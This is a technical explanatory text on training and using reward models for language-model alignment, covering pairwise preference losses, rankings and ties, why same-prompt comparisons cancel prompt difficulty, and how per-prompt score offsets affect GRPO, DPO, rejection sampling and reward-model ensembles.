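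Preference data for a reward model usually contain each response in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons. If each response's score were a separate free parameter, minimizing the loss would push the winner's score up and the loser's down without limit. Nothing would connect one pair to another, and the fitted scores could not be used to score new responses from a policy.

A reward model avoids this by computing every score from the text with one shared network. In 1973, statisticians extended the Bradley–Terry model to compute scores as weighted sums of known features. In a reward model, the features come from an embedding, the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. A comparison of two letters to a landlord can then inform the score of a letter to an employer, if the embedding captures what made one landlord letter better than the other.

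Sun and colleagues prove that this can work. As the number of comparisons grows, the network's predicted preference probabilities approach the true ones, and its rewards approach the true rewards up to an additive constant. When every comparison is between responses to the same prompt, that constant can differ from one prompt to another. The theorem has several conditions:

- The embedding is fixed, and the true reward is a smooth function of it.
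- Pairs with preference probabilities close to 0 or 1 are not too common.
- The network has a suitable size, and most of its weights are zero.
- Training comes close to the best fit that such a network can achieve.

The condition on extreme probabilities exists because a lopsided pair gives little information about the size of the reward gap. Near a probability of 0.646, an error of 0.001 in the probability changes the estimated reward gap by about 0.004. Near 0.99, the same error changes it by about 0.1. Comparisons between responses of fairly similar quality therefore measure reward gaps more precisely.

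The proof is of little use for estimating how much data a developer needs. In the least favourable case it covers, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks as n^(−s/(s + d)), where n is the number of comparisons, s measures the smoothness of the reward function and d is the number of values in the embedding. If s is 2 and d is 10, halving the bound takes 64 times as many comparisons. If d is 1,000, it takes 2^501 times as many, a number with 151 digits. Reward models learn from far fewer comparisons than this, presumably because human preferences depend on a small part of what the embedding contains.

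Sun and colleagues also question whether the Bradley–Terry loss is necessary, because picking the best of several responses requires only ranking them in the right order. They instead split each pair into two examples, one labelled as a winner and one as a loser, train an ordinary classifier on them, and use its log-odds as the reward. They compared the two approaches using six language models and two public datasets. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with simulated errors in 5% to 38% of them, and they tested each trained reward model by using it to pick the best of 500 responses.

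The Bradley–Terry loss did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifier held up better as errors increased, even though the simulated errors followed the logistic curve that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. The test did not include reinforcement learning, where the size of reward gaps matters as well as the order of the rewards. For example, doubling every reward without changing β, the weight of the penalty on policy drift, would let the policy move further from its starting point.

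### Rankings and ties

An annotator who has read a prompt can rank several responses to it with little extra reading. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 preference pairs. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses are not independent evidence. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices have about 69 billion possible outcomes, most of which contain cycles. Each response also appears in eight of the pairs. Lambert explains that scattering the pairs through the dataset made the reward model overfit because it trained on the same texts repeatedly. The InstructGPT team instead kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch and averaged their losses, so that each prompt contributes a single combined update and prompts with longer rankings do not dominate.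 This also takes less computation, since the network scores each of the nine responses once, whereas processing the 36 pairs separately would require scoring 72 responses.

Even with ordinary pairs, developers usually go through the preference data only once. On a second pass, the network can begin to memorise which response won and widen the gap between the two scores without learning why people preferred that response.

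The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as one observation. It describes the annotator as choosing the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three responses with rewards of 1.1, 0.5 and 0, the probability of ranking them in that order is

[e^1.1 / (e^1.1 + e^0.5 + e^0)] × [e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e^0)] = 0.531 × 0.622 = 0.331.

With only two responses, the Plackett–Luce formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Both models can be derived by assuming that the annotator adds an independent Gumbel error to each response's utility and ranks the responses by the totals. Lambert gives the Starling models, two early open models trained with RLHF, as examples that used Plackett–Luce.

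Ties need a separate rule, because two continuous random errors almost never make the totals exactly equal. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They discarded the incomparable pairs. For equally good clips, they gave each a label of one half, much as a draw in chess earns each player half a point. The loss becomes

L = −½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ),

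which is lowest when the two rewards are equal. If the current gap is 0.6, the loss is 0.737 and the gradient pulls the rewards together with a strength of 0.146.

Christiano and colleagues found that ties still provide significant information as long as they are not too common. However, labeling a tie as half a preference for each response does not distinguish indifference from disagreement. One annotator who finds two responses equally good has the same effect on the loss as two annotators with strong and opposite preferences, each counted at half weight. On live traffic, a developer might want to respond differently to these two cases.

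### Scoring responses separately or together

A standard reward model reads the prompt with one response, produces a score, and then does the same for the other response. The alternative is a model that reads both responses at once and predicts which one the annotator chose. For its chat characters, Meta built both kinds from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Nie and colleagues write the joint model's output as s(x, y₀, y₁) and train it with the loss

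L = −[t log σ(s) + (1 − t) log(1 − σ(s))],

where t is 1 if the annotator preferred y₀ and 0 if they preferred y₁. They placed the preferred response in either position at random, so the joint model could not learn that one position usually wins.

A joint model can compare details directly. If two letters to the landlord give different deadlines, it can use the contradiction as a sign that one of them is wrong, which a model that sees only one letter at a time cannot do. But the loss doesn't guarantee that swapping the responses will reverse the prediction, or that predictions for several responses will form a consistent order. Comparing every pair among 64 candidates would also take 2,016 joint readings, while scoring each candidate separately would take 64.

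Meta used the separate scorer for reinforcement learning. To evaluate a new version, the team calculated how often each of the two reward models preferred the new version's responses to the old version's. A policy that has learned to exploit quirks of the separate scorer may not score as well with the joint model. The check is limited because both models started from the same weights and learned from the same annotators.

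### Accuracy on Meta's traffic

Accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator chose. Nie and colleagues trained the separate scorer on increasingly large datasets and tested each version on four monthly batches. Some annotators ranked responses in logged conversations, while others chatted with a character and ranked its responses at each turn. The table shows percentage accuracy on logged conversations, with accuracy on annotators' own chats in brackets.

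| Latest training data | September 2024 | October 2024 | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 (60.8) | 57.2 (50.3) | 55.8 (50.0) | 57.5 (51.3) |
| October | 71.5 (63.4) | 72.1 (64.4) | 55.7 (51.0) | 55.5 (52.1) |
| November | 73.2 (64.5) | 74.3 (62.4) | 72.5 (62.8) | 61.9 (54.6) |
| December | 74.2 (64.4) | 73.5 (63.1) | 75.4 (64.8) | 74.2 (66.9) |

The September reward model's performance dropped on October's logged conversations and stayed lower in November and December. On later batches of annotators' own chats, it did no better than guessing. Training on each new batch greatly improved performance on that batch, with little or no loss on earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute the lack of conflict between batches to their stable annotation guidelines.

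The convergence theorem does not cover this kind of drift, because it describes what happens as comparisons accumulate from one fixed distribution.

Even a perfect reward model would score well below 100% on these tests. If the true gap between two responses is 0.6, an annotator chooses the better one only 64.6% of the time, so no model could predict single labels for such pairs more accurately. If three independent annotators agree, there is an 85.8% chance that they chose the better response. Testing only on unanimous pairs therefore removes much of the noise, but also many of the closest comparisons.

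Nie and colleagues tested the effect on pairs from user traffic, each judged by three annotators. On unanimous test pairs, a separate scorer trained only on unanimous pairs was 70.9% accurate, compared with 66.8% for a baseline without that training. On a test set with one randomly chosen label per pair, both were 59.0% accurate. The joint model's corresponding gains were 5.8 points, to 72.9%, on unanimous pairs and 1.5 points, to 60.6%, on single labels, so testing on single labels hid most of the improvement.

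The training data did not need the same filtering. A separate scorer trained on one random label per pair reached 71.0% on the unanimous test pairs, about the same as one trained only on unanimous pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss should produce this result if annotators' errors are mostly random, because their effects on the shared network average out. Nie and colleagues caution that their annotators judged how engaging a response was, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

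## Why comparing responses to the same prompt cancels difficulty

The Bradley–Terry model predicts an annotator's choice from the difference between two rewards. If a tenant's question lowers the reward for every possible answer by the same amount, subtracting one reward from the other removes that amount.

### The proof

Take any function of the prompt, f(x), and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). For two responses to the same prompt,

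r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = [r(x, y₁) + f(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + f(x)]

= r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂).

Both reward functions therefore predict the same preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for the Bradley–Terry model, but it also holds for Thurstone's model and any other rule that uses only the difference between the rewards. Prompt difficulty, d(x), is one example of a prompt-dependent offset f. If the two responses answered different prompts, f(x₁) − f(x₂) would remain in the reward difference.

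DPO relies on the same cancellation. Zhao shows that the policy with the best trade-off between reward and the penalty on drift is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible response to the prompt, which is infeasible. But Z(x) is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards, and DPO can train the policy without computing it.

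### No gradient for difficulty

Suppose a developer builds a reward model from two separate parts, r(x, y) = g(x) + q(x, y), where g sees only the prompt. If the model learns from thumbs, it predicts approval with probability p = σ(g(x) + q(x, y)). The gradient of its loss with respect to the parameters of g is

(p − t) ∇g(x),

where t is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. Let the true difficulty term be 2, and let g start at 0 while q already has the correct value of 1. The model predicts approval 73.1% of the time, but users approve 95.3% of the time, so training raises g until it reaches 2.

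With a preference pair, the gradient for the same parameters is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) [∇g(x) − ∇g(x)] = 0,

where Δ is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected one's. The prompt-only part stays where it started, whichever response the annotator chose. This is true of every pair individually, whereas random assignment balances difficulty only on average.

Most reward models have no separate term g for prompt difficulty, because one network computes the whole score from the prompt and response together. Predicting difficulty correctly would still not lower the loss, but the offset that each prompt adds to its responses' scores can drift as a side effect of updates to the shared network.

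### The same preference at two levels of difficulty

Suppose two responses have qualities of 1.0 and 0.4, and the user's leniency is 0. The table shows each response's thumbs-up rate on an easy prompt and a hard one, along with how often people would choose the better response if they saw both.

| | Easy prompt, d(x) = 2 | Hard prompt, d(x) = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rate for y₁ (quality 1.0) | 95.3% | 26.9% |
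| Thumbs-up rate for y₂ (quality 0.4) | 91.7% | 16.8% |
| Difference between the rates | 3.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Preference for y₁ side by side | 64.6% | 64.6% |

The worse response to the easy prompt gets more than three times the approval rate of the better response to the hard one. The difference in approval between the two responses to a prompt also changes with difficulty, because approval on the easy prompt is already close to 100%. Only the pairwise preference is the same in both columns, because the gap is 0.6 in each.

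### Recovering the preference from separate thumbs

The user doesn't have to choose between the responses for difficulty to cancel. Suppose the user gives each response a separate thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and write a = q(x, y₁) + d(x) and b = q(x, y₂) + d(x) for the two log-odds of approval. If the two ratings are independent once difficulty and quality are fixed, then

P(thumbs-up for y₁ only) = e^a / [(1 + e^a)(1 + e^b)],

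P(thumbs-up for y₂ only) = e^b / [(1 + e^a)(1 + e^b)].

The denominators are identical. Among cases with exactly one thumbs-up, the share in which y₁ received it is therefore

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b) = σ(q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)).

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, and d(x) has gone. The following figures use the same two responses as before.

| Outcome | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
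| Thumbs-up for y₁ only | 7.9% | 22.4% |
| Thumbs-up for y₂ only | 4.3% | 12.3% |
| Thumbs-up for both | 87.3% | 4.5% |
| Thumbs-up for neither | 0.4% | 60.8% |
| Share of single thumbs-ups that go to y₁ | 64.6% | 64.6% |

The number of thumbs-ups in a pair depends heavily on difficulty, but among pairs with exactly one thumbs-up, only quality affects which response gets it. Using only these pairs means discarding those where both ratings are the same, about 88% of the rated pairs on the easy prompt, whereas a side-by-side choice gives an answer for every pair.

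### Rasch, Chamberlain and matched pairs

The Danish statistician Georg Rasch used this method on intelligence tests. In 1966, Rasch, in *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, complained that psychologists defined the properties of a test by the population that happened to take it. He wanted to compare two test questions without knowing how able the test-takers were. His model gives a person of ability ξ the probability

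ξε / (1 + ξε)

of answering a question of easiness ε correctly. The log-odds are log ξ + log ε, which is the same additive form as difficulty plus quality. A person in Rasch's model corresponds to a prompt here, and a test question to a response.

Among people who answer exactly one of two questions correctly, the share who got question i right is εᵢ / (εᵢ + εⱼ), whatever their abilities. More generally, if a user rates several responses to a prompt and approves of exactly one, the probability that it is yᵢ is e^(qᵢ) / Σₖ e^(qₖ), where qₖ is the quality of response yₖ and the sum is over all the responses. The Plackett–Luce model for rankings gives the same probability of ranking yᵢ first.

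Rasch admitted that splitting performance into a person factor and a question factor might look bold, even artificial. He needed the assumption because people would soon recognise a repeated question, so he could not estimate each person's chance of success by asking it again and again. A developer likewise cannot have the tenant judge the same advice afresh a hundred times. *Invariance of Comparisons* explains that Rasch called the resulting property "specific objectivity" and regarded it as a general scientific principle.

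In *Analysis of Covariance With Qualitative Data* (1980), the economist Gary Chamberlain applied the method to grouped data, such as siblings or repeated observations of one person, where the groups differ in unmeasured ways. He gave each group its own constant, known as a fixed effect, and showed that conditioning on the sum of the group's outcomes removes this constant. For two yes-or-no outcomes with features z₁ and z₂, if exactly one is positive, the probability that it is the second is σ(w(z₂ − z₁)), where w is the weight to estimate. A Bradley–Terry reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features uses the same formula.

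Estimating a difficulty for every prompt along with the qualities gives the wrong answer when each prompt has only two ratings, however many prompts there are. *Panel Data*, Chamberlain's 1984 survey, cites a proof that the estimated effect of a simple two-way contrast converges to twice its true value.

The reason is easiest to see with two versions of an assistant whose quality differs by 0.6 on every prompt. When exactly one version gets a thumbs-up on a prompt, the best-fitting difficulty puts the two versions' log-odds of a thumbs-up at equal distances above and below zero. Each log-odds is then half the estimated quality gap away from zero. The better version gets the thumbs-up in 64.6% of these prompts, and to match that share, half the gap must equal 0.6, so the estimated gap is 1.2. A developer who relied on that estimate would expect people to choose the better version 76.9% of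 the time.

Epidemiologists use the same calculation in matched case–control studies. They might pair each patient with a healthy person of the same age from the same town, then check which of the two had been exposed to a chemical. Age and town affect both people's risk equally, so they cancel, just as prompt difficulty does. The manual for the statistics package Stata covers matched case–control data and fixed-effects logit under a single command, which compares outcomes only within each group.

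Besides discarding pairs, conditioning has another drawback. Chamberlain points out that it estimates effects on the log-odds but not on the probability of a positive outcome, because the latter effects depend on the group's constant. In the example, replacing y₂ with y₁ would raise the thumbs-up rate by 3.6 points on the easy prompt and by 10.1 points on the hard one. A developer who knows only that people choose y₁ 64.6% of the time cannot tell which improvement to expect.

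### Why one rated response is not enough

A thumbs-up rate of 95.3% corresponds to log-odds of 3. That 3 could be the sum of a difficulty term of 2 and a quality of 1, or of a difficulty term of 4 and a quality of −1. Even with a million ratings of that response, we could estimate the sum more precisely but not separate the two terms.

Conditioning on the total number of thumbs-ups for each prompt doesn't help either. With one rating per prompt, that total is just the rating itself, so conditioning on it leaves no information about quality.

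A developer can still make progress by adding assumptions. One option is to predict difficulty from the prompt's topic and length, assuming that prompts that match on both are equally difficult. Another is to assign response styles at random and compare only their averages. Chamberlain also describes models that assume a distribution for the group constants and let it depend on the observed features. In *Panel Data*, he calls one such distribution convenient but only an approximation, and perhaps a poor one.

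Comparing two responses to the same prompt removes the need for assumptions about how difficulty is distributed. The difficulty of the tenant's question doesn't bias the comparison, even if hard questions tend to attract a particular style of answer. The comparison still depends on four other premises, any of which can fail on live traffic.

### Difficulty adds to the log-odds

When people choose between two responses side by side, this premise holds almost by definition, because anything that shifts the two ratings unequally counts as quality. If the tenancy question widens the rating gap between two pieces of advice from 0.6 to 1.2, people choose the better one 76.9% of the time, and the reward model should learn that wider gap.

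Separate thumbs ratings depend much more on the premise, because difficulty cancels exactly only under the logistic curve. Suppose the probability of a thumbs-up instead follows the cumulative normal curve, with the log-odds divided by 1.7 so that the two curves nearly coincide. Among cases with exactly one thumbs-up, y₁ then receives it 68.0% of the time on the easy prompt and 64.8% on the hard one, so difficulty no longer cancels exactly, though its effect is small.

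Chamberlain (2010), in *Binary Response Models for Panel Data*, proved that this limitation is general. He considered two yes-or-no outcomes per group and allowed the group constant to depend on the observed features in any way. If those features have a limited range, only the logistic curve allows the data to determine the weights in general. If the range is unlimited, other curves can work too, but their estimates converge more slowly than the usual rate, at which quadrupling the data halves the error.

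If a developer derives preferences from pairs of thumbs ratings, canceling the prompt's difficulty, d(x), depends on assuming a logistic curve. If users instead choose between two responses directly, the developer still needs a curve to turn preference rates into reward gaps, but d(x) cancels whichever curve they use.

### Both responses face the same context, judge and moment

The prompt includes everything the assistant receives, so two responses to the same question may not share a prompt. If the assistant searches the web again before writing the second response, it may find a newer page on deposit law. The comparison would then partly reflect the difference in search results. The early robot clips with different starting states had the same problem more severely.

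A user's leniency also cancels when the same user judges both responses. If different users judge them, the log-odds equal the quality gap plus the difference in leniency. For example, if the users who rate y₂ are more lenient by 1, the log-odds in favour of y₁ fall from 0.6 to −0.4. When exactly one of the two responses gets a thumbs-up, it is then y₁ only 40.1% of the time, even though y₁ is the better response.

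Differences between users can distort the result even when assignment is random. Suppose a prompt has a difficulty term of 0, and 80% of users click thumbs-up on any response while the other 20% judge according to the model. If every user rates both responses, the 80% always approve of both, so only the other 20% produce pairs with exactly one thumbs-up, and y₁ gets its usual 64.6% share of those. If different users rate the two responses, a thumbs-up from someone who approves of everything can be paired with a thumbs-down from someone who judges according to the model, and y₁'s share falls to 60.6%.

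Timing matters for a similar reason. A tenant who rates one letter before the landlord replies and the other afterwards knows more the second time. Whatever changed between the two ratings will look like a difference in quality. The independence assumption also fails if the first rating influences the second, as when a good first letter makes the next one seem worse.

Ratings of two responses will still be correlated across prompts, since easy prompts tend to earn two thumbs up and hard ones two thumbs down. Rasch noted that the same pattern in test scores follows from his model. The model requires scores to be independent only for a given person, or here, ratings to be independent only for a given prompt and user.

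Sun and colleagues question whether the two responses need to answer the same prompt, since nothing in their theory requires it. They also prove that annotators pick the higher-utility response more often when the prompts differ, provided that utilities for each prompt have a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and that annotators' accuracy rises with the utility gap at a diminishing rate. This is because utilities are further apart on average when they come from different prompts.

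For example, suppose response utilities have a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, centred on 2 for the easy half of the prompts and on −2 for the hard half. An annotator who follows the logistic rule picks the higher-utility response about 72% of the time when both responses answer the same prompt, and about 84% of the time when each answers a randomly chosen prompt. The increase comes entirely from pairs with one easy and one hard prompt, on which the annotator is right about 96% of the time.

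In those pairs, however, the response to the easy prompt nearly always wins. If the unit conversion has a difficulty term of 2 and a response of quality 0.4, while the tenancy question has a difficulty term of −2 and advice of quality 1.0, the utilities are 2.4 and −1, and the conversion wins 96.8% of the time. The label is accurate in the theorem's sense but gives little information about how good either response was for its prompt. A policy only has to choose between responses to the same prompt, and making cross-prompt labels more accurate doesn't necessarily help a reward model compare those responses. Unlike same-prompt pairs, though, cross-prompt pairs do carry information about the offsets.

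### Judges are equally sensitive on every prompt

Subtraction removes an amount that difficulty adds to both rewards, but difficulty can also make the judge less able to tell the responses apart. Let κ(x) be the judge's sensitivity on a prompt, so that

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(κ(x) [q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂)]).

Sun and colleagues use a multiplier of this kind to represent an annotator's ability. When it is 0, the labels are random, and as it grows, they approach perfect accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that κ is 1 on an ordinary prompt and that a hard prompt halves it. The log-odds then fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and people choose y₁ 57.4% of the time instead of 64.6%.

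Only the product of κ and the quality gap affects the choices, so the Bradley–Terry loss cannot separate the two. The reward model will therefore learn a gap of 0.3 on the hard prompt. If it cannot distinguish such prompts from ordinary ones and the training data contains equal numbers of each, it will fit the average preference of 61.0% with a single gap of about 0.45, which is too small for the ordinary prompts.

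Halving the gap can greatly affect the trained policy. Under the formula for the best policy, training multiplies the odds of producing y₁ rather than y₂ by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.6 multiplies the odds by about 403, and a gap of 0.3 by about 20. The policy would therefore improve less on the prompts where judges find it hardest to recognise good advice.

The order of the responses stays the same, because any positive κ leaves the better response with more than half the votes. Chamberlain describes a related 1987 result by Charles Manski, who showed that an analyst can estimate the weights without specifying the curve, and that the curve may differ between groups as long as it is the same for both outcomes within a group. The method requires at least one feature with unlimited range. It recovers the weights only up to a common scale, so it can show which features people prefer,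 but not how large a reward gap each one should produce.

Rasch suggested checking his model by dividing test-takers by education or social background, or even at random, and estimating the relative easiness of two questions in each group. If the model holds, the estimates should differ only by chance. A developer could adapt this check by grouping prompts by length or topic and comparing two versions of an assistant within each group. Reliably distinguishing a preference of 64.6% from one of 57.4% would take roughly 700 pairs in each group.

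A difference between the groups could still mean either that judges are less sensitive to quality differences on long prompts or that the better version's advantage is really smaller there. Giving the same pairs to more expert judges, or giving the original judges more time, could help separate these explanations.

### The outcome does not decide which pairs enter the data

Keeping only the cases with exactly one thumbs-up is a form of selection. It does no harm because the rule doesn't depend on which response received the thumbs-up, and the formula accounts for the rule. Matched case–control studies also select people by whether they have the disease and account for this in the analysis.

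Selection does bias the comparison when it depends on which response won. Suppose the log keeps a proportion k₁ of the pairs that y₁ wins and k₂ of those that y₂ wins. The log-odds of a recorded win for y₁ then become

q(x, y₁) − q(x, y₂) + log(k₁ / k₂).

If users abandon half of the comparisons in which they would have chosen y₂, k₁/k₂ is 2 and the recorded preference for y₁ rises from 64.6% to 78.5%. If they do this only on hard prompts, the recorded preference is 78.5% on hard prompts and 64.6% on easy ones, so it depends on difficulty again. Retries can distort the preference even more, because if a product offers a second response only after a thumbs-down on the first, the second wins every pair with exactly one thumbs-up.

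Some filters depend on the outcome without favouring either response. Keeping only the pairs on which three independent annotators agree triples the log-odds, so a gap of 0.6 becomes 1.8. Tripling every gap preserves the order of the responses but makes the reward model overconfident about how often people would agree.

### Very easy and very hard prompts

Some prompts are so easy that both responses are good enough. One response might convert 26 miles to 42 kilometres and the other to 41.8. If people have no preference between them, they choose each about half the time, and the reward model correctly learns a gap of zero. Such pairs take up annotators' time but provide no information about how to improve the assistant.

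When users rate each response separately with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, very easy prompts yield few usable pairs, even if one response is better. If the difficulty term rises to 4 and the qualities stay at 1.0 and 0.4, only 1.9% of rated pairs have exactly one thumbs-up, so collecting 1,000 usable pairs would take about 54,000 rated ones. On the hard prompt, with a difficulty term of −2, it would take about 2,900. Side-by-side choices avoid this problem because the user can prefer one response even when both deserve a thumbs-up.

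At the other extreme, the judge may be unable to tell which response is better. Two letters to the landlord might cite different deadlines, and an annotator without legal training may not know which is right. The annotator's sensitivity to that difference is close to zero, so the choices split evenly, as they do for the two conversions. But a reward gap of zero is wrong here, because the letter with the wrong deadline could cost the tenant the deposit.

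The preference data alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Marking both pairs as ties would not help, since a tie also trains the reward model to give the responses equal scores. A housing lawyer would probably choose the letter with the correct deadline nearly every time, whereas no expert could add much about the conversions. If annotators have to choose without expert help, they may go by visible features such as length or a confident tone. Their choices will then no longer split evenly, and the reward model will learn a preference unrelated to the deadline.

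## Comparing reward scores across prompts

A reward model trained on same-prompt pairs might give a unit conversion a score of 3 and a piece of tenancy advice a score of 1. These scores do not show which response is better. If the developer subtracted 5 from every score on the conversion prompt, the conversion would score −2, but the model would still predict the same preferences between responses to the same prompt.

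A dataset of 10,000 prompts therefore leaves 10,000 offsets f(x) undetermined. These offsets drift during training and can come to correlate with a feature such as prompt length, which makes the resulting score differences look like differences in quality. Whether this causes problems depends on how the developer uses the scores.

### Where the offset makes no difference

When a developer samples several responses to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, the prompt's offset doesn't affect which response is kept, because it shifts every score by the same amount. Doubling all the scores wouldn't affect the choice either.

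Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, also works within one prompt. It samples a group of responses and gives response i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. If four responses score 3.0, 2.4, 2.0 and 1.4, the mean is 2.2 and the advantages are 1.37, 0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. Subtracting 5 from all four scores also lowers the mean by 5, so the advantages stay the same.

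Dividing by s also cancels any factor that multiplies all the rewards on a prompt. This helps when judges are less sensitive to quality on hard prompts and the reward model has learned reward gaps that are too small there. But it also gives four responses of almost equal quality advantages as large as those of four clearly different responses, even though the differences between the near-equal ones are mostly noise.

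Meta's chat-character team switched from online DPO, which trains on pairs of the policy's own fresh responses, to a variant of GRPO. In an A/B test, Nie and colleagues found that the switch raised breadth of engagement by 1.52%. They think GRPO did better because it uses the scores of all the responses to a prompt. The per-prompt offset in reward scores cannot explain the gain, since it cancels in both methods.

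The offset also cancels in reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift, even when the algorithm does not subtract a group mean. For one prompt, training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) r(x, y) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where both sums run over all possible responses. Replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x) adds Σ π(y | x) f(x) to J. The probabilities sum to one, so this is just f(x), whatever the policy does. Adding the same constant to the value of every policy cannot change which policy is best.

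The formula given earlier for the best policy shows where the offset goes. It is

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for r(x, y) and substituting the result into J gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β Σ π(y | x) log[π(y | x) / π*(y | x)].

The remaining sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π*. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the best policy. Adding an offset f(x) to the reward multiplies both exp(r(x, y)/β) and Z(x) by e^(f(x)/β), and the two factors cancel in π*.

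For example, suppose the original policy writes one of two letters to the landlord with equal probability, their rewards are 1.1 and 0.5, and β is 0.5. The best policy writes the first letter 76.9% of the time. That percentage would be the same if the rewards were 3.1 and 2.5.

In DPO, as explained earlier, Z(x) cancels between the two responses. That leaves a loss that depends only on the policy in training, π, and the original policy, π₀:

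L = −log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)]).

The quantity β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] then serves as an implicit reward. Its offset is fixed only because the policy's probabilities must sum to one. In the example, the implicit rewards of the two letters are 0.21 and −0.39, whether the original rewards were 1.1 and 0.5 or 3.1 and 2.5. The implicit rewards measure how each letter compares with the original policy's usual output for that prompt, so they don't indicate which prompts have good responses.

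An offset can still slow reinforcement learning. Many algorithms estimate how to improve the policy by weighting each sampled response by its reward. The offset's effect on this estimate averages to zero over many samples, but it adds noise in a small batch, especially if offsets vary more between prompts than rewards do between responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the group mean, or a separate network's prediction of the average reward for the prompt, removes most of this noise.

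### Where scores mislead

Any rule that applies one threshold to different prompts depends on the offsets. Meta's rejection sampling procedure adds the best candidate for each prompt to the training set only if its score reaches a fixed threshold. The offsets don't affect which candidate is best for a prompt, but they do affect whether it reaches the threshold. If the threshold were 2, the procedure would keep the conversion that scored 3 and discard the tenancy advice that scored 1, even if no assistant could have given better advice. The training set would then contain too many prompts with high offsets.

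The same problem arises when a developer removes low-scoring conversations from a dataset, passes a request to a human because the best response scored badly, or caps rewards at a fixed maximum. It also arises when a developer compares average scores from different months, because the mix of prompts may have changed. Comparing two versions of an assistant on the same prompts avoids this problem because each prompt's offset cancels in the difference.

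Nie and colleagues ran into the problem when selecting hard prompts for reinforcement learning. They first followed a common rule of thumb and chose the prompts whose responses had the lowest average scores. Those scores often reflected stylistic factors, such as length and the number of turns in the conversation. The reward model gave systematically lower scores to longer conversations, so the selection contained four times too many role-play and romantic prompts.

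The team then selected prompts by the variance of the scores across several responses to each prompt. An offset shifts all of those scores equally, so it doesn't change their variance. The invented scores below show the difference.

| Prompt | Scores of four responses | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit conversion | 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 | 3.05 | 0.01 |
| Tenancy dispute | 2.0, 1.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
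| Long role-play | −1.0, −1.1, −1.2, −1.3 | −1.15 | 0.01 |

A developer who chooses the prompt with the lowest mean score would pick the role-play, where the assistant may already be doing well. Choosing the prompt with the highest variance would instead lead them to the tenancy dispute, where some responses score much better than others and the policy can learn from the difference.

Variance is an imperfect measure of difficulty, though. If the assistant fails equally badly every time, all its responses get similar scores and the prompt looks easy. Variance also depends on the judges' sensitivity. If their sensitivity on a prompt is halved, the learned gaps between scores are halved too, and the variance falls to a quarter. Selecting by variance would then miss some of the prompts on which annotators most need expert help. Nie and colleagues still list low scores as an alternative criterion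 when they describe their reinforcement learning stage, so they may not have abandoned it completely.

### Centring the scores

The offset also causes problems when a developer combines several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) studies such ensembles as a defence against policies that exploit the errors of a single reward model, and points out that the median and minimum of several scores are meaningless if each model has its own offset.

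Suppose reward models A and B each give the first response 1 and the second 0, while model C gives them 0 and 2. The median scores are 1 and 0, so the first response wins. Now add 5 to both of B's scores and 2 to both of C's. The medians become 2 and 4, so the second response wins, although each model's predicted preferences are unchanged. The mean does not have this problem, because these additions raise the mean score of both responses by the same amount.

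Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero. The loss for one pair becomes

L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + η [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]²,

where η is a small positive number. (They print the penalty with a plus sign in an objective to be maximised, which would have the opposite effect, but their description makes the intention clear.) The first term depends only on the difference between the scores and the second only on their sum. If training could set the two scores freely, the penalty would turn 3.0 and 2.4 into 0.3 and −0.3 and leave the gap of 0.6 alone. In a shared network the two terms can interfere slightly, which is a reason to keep η small.

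Centring does not make scores a measure of quality across prompts. It sets the average score of each training pair to about zero, so a pair of excellent answers to one prompt and a pair of useless answers to another both average about zero. A response that scores 0.3 is better than the average training response to that prompt, which may have been good or bad. The centring penalty is well suited to putting several reward models on a common scale for one prompt, which is what Eisenstein and colleagues needed.

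Their experiments also show that preference data can leave more than the offset undetermined. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, combining five random seeds for pretraining with five for the later training on preferences. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. On a Reddit summary task, the largest models trained this way averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds chose different responses from the same 16 candidates more than half the time. Offsets cannot explain that disagreement, because they don't affect which response to a given prompt scores highest.

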